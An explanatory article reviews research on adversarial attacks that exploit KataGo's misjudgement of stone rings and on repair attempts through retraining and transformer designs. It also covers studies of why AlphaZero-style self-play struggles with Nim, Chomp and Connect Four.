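In one example, 16 black stones form a ring along the edge of a five-by-five square. White holds every point next to the ring, inside and outside, except three empty points on the outside, each touching a different black stone. The ring therefore has three liberties. Two opposite corner stones touch none of these empty points, and we can follow the liberty count at one of these corners. Changing the other corner stone to white breaks the ring, but White's inside group is still surrounded and Black still has the same three liberties.

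| Layers | Count with the ring complete | Count with the ring broken |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 | 6 | 3 |
| 24 | 9 | 3 |
| 32 | 12 | 3 |

A program that counts 12 liberties for the ring will predict that the ring will survive a race it is about to lose. This would explain why KataGo does not respond to the encirclement and estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture.

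To count correctly, the network would need to track where each message came from or which stones it had already counted. Wu compares the error to a common programming mistake, in which a procedure explores a network of connections without recording where it has been, so it works on trees but fails on loops. The better method uses more of the network's capacity, and training does little to favor it. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up every few years and usually makes the Go news. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are extremely common, but the network needs only a few layers to take in the whole shape.

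Wu's main evidence is that in many positions KataGo misjudges, he found that breaking the ring removes the error, even if the inside group is still surrounded. It makes no difference whether the liberties are inside or outside the ring. The explainer's author had doubted that miscounting could fully explain the errors, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports his account, since those groups don't form large rings.

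In the 2023 forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek asked how Wu could know any of this without having reverse-engineered the network. Wu answered, "Definitely it's not proven!" But he pointed out that KataGo also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, so he could see how each edit changed the predicted fate of each group. Years earlier, he had trained networks with too few layers to carry information across the whole board. If a long chain of stones had two eyes at one end, these networks predicted that the stones near the eyes would live, but their predictions for the distant stones were uncertain, although all the stones in a chain live or die together. This is good evidence that convolutional networks relay information along a group.

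In the same thread, Wu, KataGo's developer, recalled testing Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thought, MiniGo in 2020 or 2021. All of them misjudged rings, so he had known about the weakness well before the adversary exploited it.

These tests are strong evidence that rings trigger the error. The evidence that the network counts liberties twice is weaker, because a network could misjudge rings for other reasons. Wu said he was over 70% confident, but only in the general idea that rings are hard for convolutional networks and too rare in the training games.

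### Traces of the ring inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the error in KataGo's activations, the numbers each layer calculates while the network evaluates a position. They prepared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. In the clearest pair, the edit did not change the score, the best moves, or any group's fate or number of liberties. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

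The researchers first compared nine versions of the network on the same ring position. The last two versions had trained on rings, and the other seven had not. All nine produced similar activations up to about layer 11, but from about layer 21 the newest version differed sharply from the seven that had not trained on rings. This suggests that the retraining mostly changed how the network combines information in its later layers and left its early processing of the stones much the same.

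The researchers then looked at individual channels, the separate maps of the board that make up each layer. Two of the 256 channels in layer 26 changed across the entire board between an older network and the retrained one. The same two stood out when the researchers used only the older network and compared positions with the ring intact and broken. The change was fainter when the ring was safe from capture, and it disappeared when the ring was broken in both positions being compared.

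The last comparison rules out the possibility that these channels respond strongly to any small edit. But the researchers didn't alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgment improved. They also noted that differences first appear in earlier layers, so layer 26 may show the effects of the mistake and not its origin. The channels might, for example, reflect the network's estimate of who is winning, which would fit the weaker response in positions where the ring was safe. The finding narrows the search for the fault but doesn't confirm that the network miscounts liberties.

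### Training KataGo on rings

If rings are too rare in the training games, adding more should help. Wu began adding them in December 2022. He spent several hours preparing positions from the adversary's games, many of them in versions that gave the same group different numbers of liberties. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from these positions. Wu later added rings that other Go players had found, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

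The original adversary's win rate fell considerably over the next six months. Early on, Wu wrote in the forum thread that a retrained network had improved mainly in positions close to the final capture. He expected the improvement to spread, over successive networks, back to the earlier moves that make a capture possible.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, after 12 and 17 months of this training. They also built two repaired programs of their own. One went through nine rounds of attack and defence, and the other replaced the convolutional network with a different design. The original adversary never beat the December network, and it rarely or never beat the other repaired programs. For each of them, however, the researchers could train a new adversary that won often:

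| Repaired program | New attack | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training computation, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
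| After nine rounds | Cyclic, ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The computation figures include the computation used for the earlier adversaries that the researchers started from. The vision transformer's figure is so high because the program trained only briefly.

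The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring. It relies on the superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. The adversary prepares a group that ought to be dead. KataGo then plays a pointless move beside it, which lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally take one stone back at once, but superko forbids it here. The adversary uses the extra turn to make a second eye, which saves the group.

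*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes one such game. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. From move 206 it offered the adversary two stones several times, at first without harm. The adversary made an eye at the top of the board on move 263, after which another such offer there would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo made that offer on move 344. It did the same on the left side of the board on move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

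This mistake is strange because KataGo's network receives the superko rules as input, including which moves they currently forbid. The gift would gain nothing even without the rule. In *Beyond the board*, an online discussion of the results, Wu wrote that he suspects the network overgeneralized from all the games in which the rule didn't matter. The choice of superko rule almost never affects the correct move, and similar shapes are common in ordinary games, where they do no harm. When Wu changed the rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same.

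In the gift attack, the punishment comes only two or three moves after the gift, so a deeper search usually finds the problem. The attack's success drops sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits. Even so, this network is superhuman at 512 visits, and it needs only about 64 to reach that level. Retraining on rings probably didn't cause the fault, because Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged positions from the gift attack.

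Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newest cyclic attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had dropped from 91% to zero in 200 games, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary with the larger ring, starting from an earlier cyclic adversary. The additional training took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 processor, less than 1% of the computation used to train KataGo.

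Retraining may still have removed many ways of attacking KataGo. The cyclic adversary that beat the December network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original adversary varied the shape more. Tseng and colleagues suspect this is because fewer shapes worked against the retrained network.

Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had beaten the original KataGo, needed more than 20 attempts to copy this attack against KataGo at 512 visits. He succeeded after making his decisive move also threaten some other stones, which may have drawn KataGo's search away from the ring. The larger ring was easier to copy, and he used it to beat the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He also managed the gift attack, but only against KataGo without search.

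### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu chose his training positions by hand and had to wait for someone to find each new attack. Tseng and colleagues automated both steps. Their defender started as the KataGo network that had lost to the original adversary. In each round, they trained the defender until its results against the current adversary levelled off, then trained the adversary to beat the improved defender. The defender played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

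Learning to resist a known attack took little computation. In the first round, the defender's results levelled off after about 14 GPU-days (days of computation on a V100), compared with 21,681 for KataGo's training. Over all nine rounds, the defenders used 282 GPU-days and the adversaries 5,114. With 256 visits a move, each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, but its win rate seldom reached 100%, even though these adversaries play Go badly.

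At 16 visits or more, the final defender usually beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. Before this experiment, a commenter on the LessWrong explainer had described how such a contest might go on forever, with the adversary moving its rings from corner to corner and the defender forgetting the first corner by the time the adversary had used all four. Tseng and colleagues think the defender retained what it had learned partly because its training data still included games from earlier rounds. However, this knowledge often didn't protect it against the next adversary.

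All nine adversaries attacked rings, but they varied the size and position of the ring and the group inside it, and some also set up fights over single stones. These differences are minor to a human, since anyone who can defend against one of the attacks can almost certainly defend against the rest. The ninth adversary also won 36% of its games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against that network. Training on Wu's hand-picked positions and the nine automated rounds had evidently left some of the same weaknesses.

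The researchers trained another adversary against the final defender, this time starting from an early version that didn't yet use rings. It found its own ring attack, which uses bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. It normally keeps the stones connected, because if the opponent plays in the gap, the player can connect on the other side. The adversary leads the defender to build a ring containing several of these joints, fills most of the ring's liberties, and threatens to cut one joint. The defender makes the usual connecting move, which fills one of its own last liberties, and the adversary then captures the whole ring. The defender could have saved the ring by capturing any of several of the adversary's exposed stones.

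This example suggests how good habits can produce the mistake. Connecting a bamboo joint is normally the right response to such a threat, but a player who counted the ring's liberties would see that this was an exception.

The nine rounds made the program harder to beat when it searched deeply. The bamboo-joint adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and another new adversary's win rate fell from 91% to 5%. These adversaries might have done better with longer training. Tseng and colleagues point out that the original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding an attack that worked against deep search. The ninth-round adversary also won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, even though it had never trained against more than 512.

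The extra defence weakened the program's ordinary play only slightly. At 4,096 visits, its estimated rating was 5,017, which is 107 points below the original KataGo's and still far above any human's.

### Replacing the convolutional network

If rings defeat KataGo because a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points, a network without this limit should do better. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition. It divides the board into squares of two by two points, and every layer can combine information from any of them, however far apart.

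The researchers trained this program from scratch by self-play. They estimated that it was about as strong as a top human at 32,768 visits and superhuman at 65,536. The program won two of the three games against professionals described in *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website.

The original cyclic adversary had trained only against a convolutional network, but it won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at that setting and found it the easiest of these opponents to attack.

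The transformer had only 16 layers, which may be too few to analyse a large ring, so the researchers built a smaller one on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the program gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. Wu had found the same pattern in convolutional networks. With 2,048 visits, the program evaluated the complete ring correctly.

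More self-play didn't help either. The transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it became stronger, and so did a convolutional program trained for comparison. The convolutional program became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so the transformer may have a slight advantage.

These results are strong evidence against convolution as the sole cause. A commenter on *Beyond the board* who had previously blamed convolution conceded the point. Wu had been more cautious, saying in 2023 that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. The results are also consistent with part of his explanation, that the faulty counting method is simpler than the correct one and the training games contain almost nothing to distinguish them. A transformer could learn the same shortcut for the same reason, but Tseng and colleagues didn't examine their network's internal calculations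 to see whether it had.

The design of the network still seems to make some difference. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju and colleagues compared a small convolutional network with a hybrid of the same depth that had a transformer block after every two or three convolutional ones. Both networks played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary from positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded against the convolutional network 70% of the time and against the hybrid 24%. The hybrid also predicted the ring's eventual owner more accurately, with an average squared error of 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. Complete confidence in the wrong owner would score 4.

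This result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against the hybrid, and resisting an existing attack had always been easier. Tseng and colleagues had suggested that self-play might cause the weakness because it explores too narrowly. But unlike KataGo, both of the 19-by-19 networks that Ju and colleagues tested had learned from a million human games, with no self-play. This is limited evidence, since small networks make many mistakes, but it suggests that a shortage of rings in the training data may be enough to cause the problem, whether humans or programs played the games.

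KataGo itself has now adopted transformers. The release notes for May 2026, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list experimental support for training them. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which analyses games with KataGo, reports that the new networks misread complicated fights less often. Neither source describes a test against a newly trained adversary, and Tseng and colleagues didn't test the larger convolutional networks that KataGo began to release in May 2024. The current networks may resist cyclic attacks better than the older ones, but greater strength and a transformer design are not enough reason to expect it.

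In October 2025, KataGo's developers also added an optional search feature for people who use the program to analyse games. If KataGo overlooks a good move and finds it only when the user steps further into a variation, it can store that move and use it when the user steps back. This may help with individual blind spots, but it doesn't train the network.

### One bug or many?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". The failed repairs give this claim some support. In the cyclic games that the researchers show, a human could have defended by capturing the group inside the ring before the opponent captured the ring itself. This defence can be explained in one sentence and works for a ring of any size, but the programs trained on many rings and still lost when the shape changed.

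The claim goes somewhat further than the evidence. Tseng and colleagues tested how the programs play and evaluate positions, and poor play doesn't prove that a network has no representation of a ring. The activations at layer 26 change when a ring is broken, even when nothing else important on the board changes. So the network responds to the ring in some way, but that response could be part of the miscount rather than a usable concept.

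Wu draws a different conclusion from the same results. In *Beyond the board* he argues that the term "cyclic attack" covers an enormous number of different situations. A ring may have a large eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may be racing against another group outside. The groups can all have different numbers of liberties, and there may be a ring within the ring. Ordinary fights between large groups vary just as much, but self-play covers them reasonably well. Wu thinks too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings. Many errors therefore remain, and an adversary settles on one or two of them more or less by chance.

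On this account, both of the explainer's possibilities are partly right. A human can describe most of the successful attacks as one bug, but a network that learns from examples has to correct a wide range of errors. This fits poorly with the blind-spot view, which predicted that training on some rings would protect against others, because such training protects only partly. Over the first four rounds of the nine-round experiment, the defenders got better at resisting a cyclic adversary they had never faced, one that had trained against the December KataGo. After that, they stopped improving against it. If each defender had merely memorised its training positions, there would have been little reason to expect any improvement.

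The evidence from attacks that don't use rings is thinner but supports the blind-spot view somewhat more. Tseng and colleagues started only two of their new adversaries from a version that didn't yet use rings. One found the gift attack, and the other found the ring attack with bamboo joints. Two attempts are too few to tell how many other kinds of attack exist, but the gift attack failed against deep search, and Wu fixed it within months. Other known gaps also involve unusual situations or calculations that span the board. The transformer lost one of its professional games after it misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated corner opening. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness until its developers added positions from that opening to the training. KataGo now starts about 14% of its self-play games from chosen positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches.

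Ju and colleagues found that the networks also struggle with ladders, sequences in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board. Whether the group escapes can depend on a single stone on the far side. They froze their trained networks and added a small output layer to test whether the internal activations contained the answer. This layer predicted the outcome correctly 59% of the time with the convolutional network and 80% with the hybrid. Human players find ladders fairly simple, so both rings and ladders are cases in which these networks struggle with a rule that people can apply over any distance.

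The experiments don't show whether attackers would eventually run out of successful ring attacks. Three of the nine adversaries did poorly against the defenders they trained on, but the ninth adversary beat those defenders too, so the researchers think the three had got stuck on weak attacks, not that the defenders were becoming secure. Finding new attacks used 18 times as much computation as defending against them, and the experiment ended when the computing budget ran out. Because defending against each known attack takes so little computation, Tseng and colleagues still think that training on a large enough collection might make a Go program fully secure. They suggest developing faster ways to find attacks, or training a program against a varied population of opponents. A program could also keep learning while it plays.

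## Nim, Chomp and Connect Four, where the correct move is known

Nobody can count all of KataGo's mistakes, because nobody knows the best move in most Go positions. Researchers notice a mistake only when an opponent punishes it or a deeper search finds a better move. For some smaller games, they have an oracle, a program that works out the exact result of every position, so they can also catch bad moves that the opponent failed to punish. They can then measure how often an agent wins separately from how well it has learned the principle behind the winning moves.

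### Nim and the nim-sum

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps. Whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, which means that both players always have the same moves available. Chess and Go are not impartial, because each player has their own pieces.

The mathematician Charles Bouton published a complete strategy for Nim in 1901. It relies on the nim-sum, written ⊕. To calculate it, write the size of each heap in binary and look at one column at a time. The nim-sum has a 1 in every column that contains an odd number of 1s and a 0 in every other column. Here is the calculation for heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

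| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Nim-sum** | **1** | **0** | **0** | **1** |

The nim-sum is 1001 in binary, or 9. The player to move can win unless the nim-sum is 0, in which case they lose against perfect play. Every move from a nim-sum of 0 makes it nonzero, because a move changes exactly one heap, but from any other nim-sum some move brings it to 0. A player who keeps making such moves eventually takes the last counter, because the empty board also has a nim-sum of 0.

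To find a winning move when the nim-sum is *s*, look for a heap *x* that becomes smaller when it is replaced by

$$x' = x \oplus s$$

With *s* = 9, the heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7 would have to grow to 8, 10, 12 and 14, which the rules don't allow. The heap of 9 would shrink to 0, so the only winning move is to remove all of it.

Now suppose that someone covers the last heap partway through a game, when it could hold anything from 0 to 9 counters. If the other heaps are still 1, 3, 5 and 7, their nim-sum is 0, so the player to move is losing only if the covered heap is empty. If the others are 1, 2, 5 and 7, their nim-sum is 1, and the player to move is losing only if the covered heap holds one counter. Whatever the four visible heaps look like, exactly one of the ten possible sizes makes the position lost. If all ten sizes are equally likely, seeing four heaps out of five tells you nothing about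 who is winning. (Covering a small heap can leave a clue, because it has too few possible sizes to cancel every nim-sum.)

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) contrast this with chess and Go, where seeing part of the board usually gives some indication of the result. A chess player who is a queen ahead on the visible half of the board is probably winning.

Each digit of the nim-sum is a parity, meaning that it depends only on whether the number of 1s in that binary position across the heaps is odd or even. Neural networks learn most easily when some features of the input correlate with the right answer, because training can strengthen those features and then refine the result. If the digits are random, a set that leaves out even one of them has no correlation with their parity, so training has no partly right answer to improve on. *NIM*, a Queen Mary University of London web page for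 playing the game, also explains that boards that look different can be of the same strategic type. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are lost for the player to move, and so are two heaps of 4, but heaps of 3, 5 and 7 are a win.

Wrong labels make parity even harder to learn. In earlier experiments, Zhou and Riis found that a modest share of wrong labels could reduce a network to guessing. Self-play produces wrong labels whenever a player loses from a winning position, because the value head learns from the result of the game.

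A neural network can carry out Nim's winning rule, at least on a small board. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had a large language model write every weight of a network from the rules of a game, with no training. The Nim network played perfectly in all 512 positions of a three-heap game, but networks built the same way for two chess endgames succeeded in only 0.57% and 9.13% of full games. Self-play produces roughly the opposite results, excellent in chess and poor in Nim, because Nim's strategy is easy to write down but hard to discover from the results of games.

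### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis define two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best achievable result, a win or a draw, against any opponent from the game's standard starting position. An expert plays an optimal move in every legal position. These levels correspond to an older distinction between weakly solved games, for which an optimal strategy from the start is known, and strongly solved games, for which the best move in every position is known.

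In one of their examples, a Nim board has one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by removing the heap of two. After that, every move removes a heap of one, so neither player can make a mistake. An agent can become a champion on this board by memorising one move, but an expert must also know what to do when the heap of two is still there and some of the others have gone. It then has to calculate parity, because it should take both counters from the heap of two if the number of single heaps is even and one counter if it is odd.

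In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) make a related distinction between superhuman and perfect play. Perfect play requires an optimal move in every legal position, which is also Zhou and Riis's requirement for an expert. KataGo is superhuman but does not meet even the weaker standard of a champion, because it loses to the cyclic adversary from the normal starting position.

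### Where self-play stalls in Nim

Zhou and Riis built an AlphaZero-style agent for Nim and trained it separately on boards with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board was the one described above, and the larger boards added heaps of 11 and 13. The network was an LSTM, which reads its input one item at a time and keeps a running memory.

After each round of training, the researchers rated the new agent by playing it against its earlier versions. They also used the nim-sum to check how often the policy head's favourite move was a winning one, and how often the value head correctly identified which player was winning:

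| Heaps | Positions | Visits per move | Rating against earlier versions | Policy head | Value head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | Rose quickly | Much better than random | 90% correct |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Rose slowly | Smaller advantage | Over 60% correct |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | Stalled after about 420 rounds | Almost the same as random | About 50% correct |

The 90% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a program that called every position a win would score the same. By the counting argument above, exactly a tenth of the five-heap positions are lost for the player to move. On the seven-heap board, over 90% of positions are wins, so a value head that is right half the time hasn't even learned that wins are more common. This imbalance may not appear in the self-play data, because the players alternate and each game labels about half its positions as wins and half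 as losses.

The ratings don't show that any of these agents is a champion either, because they measure improvement against older versions of the same agent, and a champion must be able to compete with every opponent.

In the five-heap starting position, the agent's policy head gave 97.9% of its probability to the winning move. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap, but the policy head gave 97.4% to taking eight. The value head correctly rated taking eight as a loss. Even so, the search failed to find the winning move after more than four million visits, only about nine of which went to that move. The search had tried the move early on, so the value head was presumably wrong about the resulting position as well. The game has only 3,840 positions, and a simple program could work out the result of every one with far less computation.

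In a six-heap position, the four moves to which the policy head gave the highest probability all lost, but search found the winning move within 65,536 visits. In the seven-heap starting position, the policy head spread its probability almost evenly over the legal moves, and the value head rated the resulting positions as roughly equal. Taking seven counters from the heap of 11 wins, but that move received only about 1% of the first four million visits.

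### Is the network or the training to blame?

Zhou and Riis ran two more experiments to find the cause. In one, they replaced the network with tables that store separate numbers for every position, and kept the rest of the training the same. A table can represent any strategy, but training on one position doesn't change its entries for the others. On the five-heap board, the policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the policy network's. The value table did about as well as the value network. Many of the right moves could therefore be learned from the self-play games, but the policy network had failed to learn them. Tables wouldn't solve the problem on large boards, though, because most positions there never come up in training.

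The other experiment used a version of Nim in which one player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. Parity doesn't matter in this version. The best strategy is to take one counter at a time, which saves as many moves as possible for later. The network learned this strategy within ten rounds of training.

The second experiment shows that the training code worked and that the network could read the board. It is weaker evidence that parity caused the failure in ordinary Nim, because "always take one counter" is simpler than the ordinary Nim strategy in almost every way. A better comparison would be a game with a complicated strategy that doesn't depend on parity.

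The way the board was presented may also have made the task harder. The input showed each remaining counter as a 1 and each removed counter as a 0, so the network had to count the counters in each heap before it could combine the heap sizes in binary. Zhou and Riis don't claim to have proved that self-play can't master Nim. They suggest trying networks that ignore the order of the heaps, which doesn't affect the game.

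### Missed wins in Leela Chess Zero

Zhou and Riis also looked for similar mistakes in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero and trained far more heavily than their Nim agents. In three positions, the policy head preferred another move to the winning one:

| Position | Policy head's favourite | Probability of the winning move | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
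| Checkmate in two moves, starting with a queen sacrifice | A knight move, 60.7% | 16.0% | Found the checkmate after 15 visits |
| A position built to resemble a small game of Nim | A losing pawn move, 50.4% | 20.7% | Preferred the winning move after 3 visits |
| Checkmate in five moves, from a game against Stockfish | A rook check, 35.9% | 16.5% | Failed to find the checkmate after more than a million visits |

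Only the Nim-like position is clearly related to parity. Neither player wants to move on one side of the board, so spare pawn moves on the other side decide who has to. The policy head chose the wrong pawn move, but the value head gave White a 90% chance of winning after the right one and 18% after the wrong one. Leela's network therefore had the information needed to correct the mistake almost at once.

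The missed checkmate in five is a more serious failure. Zhou and Riis note that a traditional chess program, which searches the possible replies more systematically, would normally find the checkmate almost instantly. But the failure looks like an ordinary gap in the search rather than a problem with odd and even numbers. Three selected positions can't show how often Leela makes such mistakes, and the output probabilities don't show whether the network itself looks ahead.

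### Chomp and Connect Four

Kong and colleagues tested AlphaZero-style agents on two other games where the correct move is known. In Connect Four, players take turns dropping discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. The first player can force a win by starting in the centre column.

Chomp is an impartial game played on a rectangle of squares. A player picks a square and removes it along with every square below it, to its right, or both. The top-left square is poisoned, and whoever has to take it loses. The oracle gives each position *s* a Grundy number:

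$$g(s) = \operatorname{mex}\{g(s') : s' \text{ is one move from } s\}$$

Here "mex" means the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that isn't in the set. A position is lost for the player to move exactly when its Grundy number is 0. The same is true in Nim, where the Grundy number is the nim-sum. The oracle can calculate these numbers by working backwards from the end of the game, but nobody knows a simple formula for them on most boards.

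The agents used 800 visits a move. Kong and colleagues trained one version by ordinary self-play. For another version, they added a term to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} - \lambda \sum_a q(a \mid s) \log p(a \mid s)$$

The first two terms are the usual ones for the policy and value heads. In the last term, *p* is the policy head's probability for move *a*, *q* puts almost all its weight on the moves the oracle labels best, and λ sets how much the term counts. The oracle supplied labels only during training, not during play.

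The researchers then had each version play 60 games against itself, and also tested it on positions reached by random moves:

| Game | Training | Moves matching the oracle | Perfect games | Matches in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With oracle labels | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Self-play | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
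| Chomp, 9×10 | With oracle labels | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Self-play | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | With oracle labels | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

The Connect Four figures somewhat exaggerate the number of serious mistakes. The oracle ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so it counts a winning move as a mistake if another move wins sooner. But some mistakes did change the result under perfect play. In one game, the self-play agent opened in the sixth column, which turned a forced win into a forced loss. Both sides then made more mistakes, and the first player won anyway.

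If this had been a training game, it would have trained the value head to score the losing opening as a win. Kong and colleagues checked how often players won from lost positions in their 60 games. In Connect Four, the player to move won from 14.4% of the positions that the oracle labelled lost. The figure was only 3% to 4% in Chomp, although the self-play agents matched the oracle less often there, so wrong labels can't fully explain the agents' mistakes.

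In Chomp, the self-play agents played the wrong first move in all 60 games on both rectangular boards. A winning first move is hard to find, because only two of the 90 squares win on the 9×10 board and only one of the 110 on the 10×11 board. The agents usually began to play consistently well once most of the board was gone.

The same kind of agent played without a mistake in the games that Kong and colleagues recorded on 9×9 and 10×10 boards. The first player can always win on a square board with a simple strategy. They take the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, a row and a column, and then copy each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. The recorded games follow this pattern. An agent that plays this way only needs to handle positions with two arms, so it could win every game it starts on a square board while knowing almost nothing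 about the rest of Chomp.

Oracle labels greatly improved play on the rectangular boards, although the network design, the search and the number of self-play games stayed the same. The network could therefore learn much better play than it had found by itself. This suggests that, at least in Chomp, the training signal was partly responsible for the weaker play, and not the network alone. Kong and colleagues say that their experiments don't fully isolate this cause, and more self-play might also have helped. Each Chomp agent trained on only about 7,000 games and each Connect Four agent on about 14,000.

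The 10×11 agent with oracle labels comes closest to being a champion without being an expert. It played 60 perfect games but chose a wrong move in six of the 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that it may have become unreliable in positions that perfect play never reaches. It played the full games only against itself, so they don't prove that it would beat every opponent.

The experiments also don't show that any of these agents is superhuman, because the researchers compared them with an oracle, not with people or strong programs. A Connect Four player that loses its advantage on the first move could clearly play better. The results show that self-play can produce reasonable moves without finding the best ones, but not how often this happens with much stronger agents.

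### Does a second position solve the problem?

In later work, Riis (2024), in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, proposed showing the network two consecutive positions, or frames, instead of one. This can make Nim much easier. Suppose you leave heaps of 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of 0, and your opponent reduces the 5 to 4. The new nim-sum depends only on the heap that changed:

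$$5 \oplus 4 = 1$$

You can now look for a move that makes the same change, without recomputing the nim-sum. Reducing the 3 to 2 works, because 3 ⊕ 2 is also 1. This leaves heaps of 2, 4 and 6, whose nim-sum is 0 again. A network given the previous and current positions can use this method, but one given only the current position must compute the nim-sum from all the heaps.

Riis tested this with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. He trained two networks on a million examples labelled with the winning moves. This time he gave them the heap sizes in binary. The network that saw one position chose a winning move in about 8% of the test examples. The network that saw two positions reached 54% after 23 passes through the training data and over 99.99% by the end of training.

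The second network seems to have learned in stages. After 23 passes, it chose a wrong move in 46,206 of the 100,000 test positions. In all but two of these, only the lowest binary digit of the heap change was wrong. Further training corrected that digit. These results don't show what calculation the network had learned.

A teacher supplied the correct moves, and every example began with a position whose nim-sum was 0. In an actual game, the player has to reach such a position first, and the two-frame method doesn't cover how to do that. Riis gives the example of a single heap of two counters. With no previous position to compare, a player might take one counter by default, and the opponent would then take the last one and win. Riis says he has not shown that self-play can master Nim.

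His other solutions also stop short of this. In one, a network learned four simple strategies from examples rather than discovering them through self-play. Each strategy removes a fixed number of counters at a time (one, two, four or eight) when it can. Playing a strategy to the end of the game gives information about the digits of the nim-sum. Using up to four of these trial games, the program correctly identified the winner in all 2,000 test positions, compared with 76.8% when it used one strategy.

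Another solution is to read one heap at a time and update a running nim-sum. This works from any starting position because it doesn't require knowing the previous move. The AI researcher John Schulman suggested feeding heaps to a network this way after the logician Harvey Friedman proposed Nim as a challenge for AI. Riis proves that a simple network can do this if it takes another step for each heap, but he reports no training experiments with it. Zhou and Riis's LSTM also read the board in sequence, but it didn't learn the rule through self-play.

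Kong and colleagues combined several frames with self-play in Chomp. Their agent saw the three latest positions and did no better than the ordinary one. It matched the oracle on 48.3% of moves on the 9×10 board and 46.3% on the 10×11 board. This doesn't refute Riis's method, because a Chomp move can remove squares from many rows at once and so doesn't reveal a simple change like the one in Nim. None of these studies tested self-play with several frames in Nim.

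### How far the results apply to Go and chess

The Nim experiments used small agents, and Zhou and Riis ran their searches on eight CPUs. Better networks or longer training might improve the results considerably. Greater scale might not fix every weakness, since KataGo trained on vastly more games and still misjudged rings of stones. But a small agent's failure at Nim is poor evidence that a much larger one has learned nothing general about Go.

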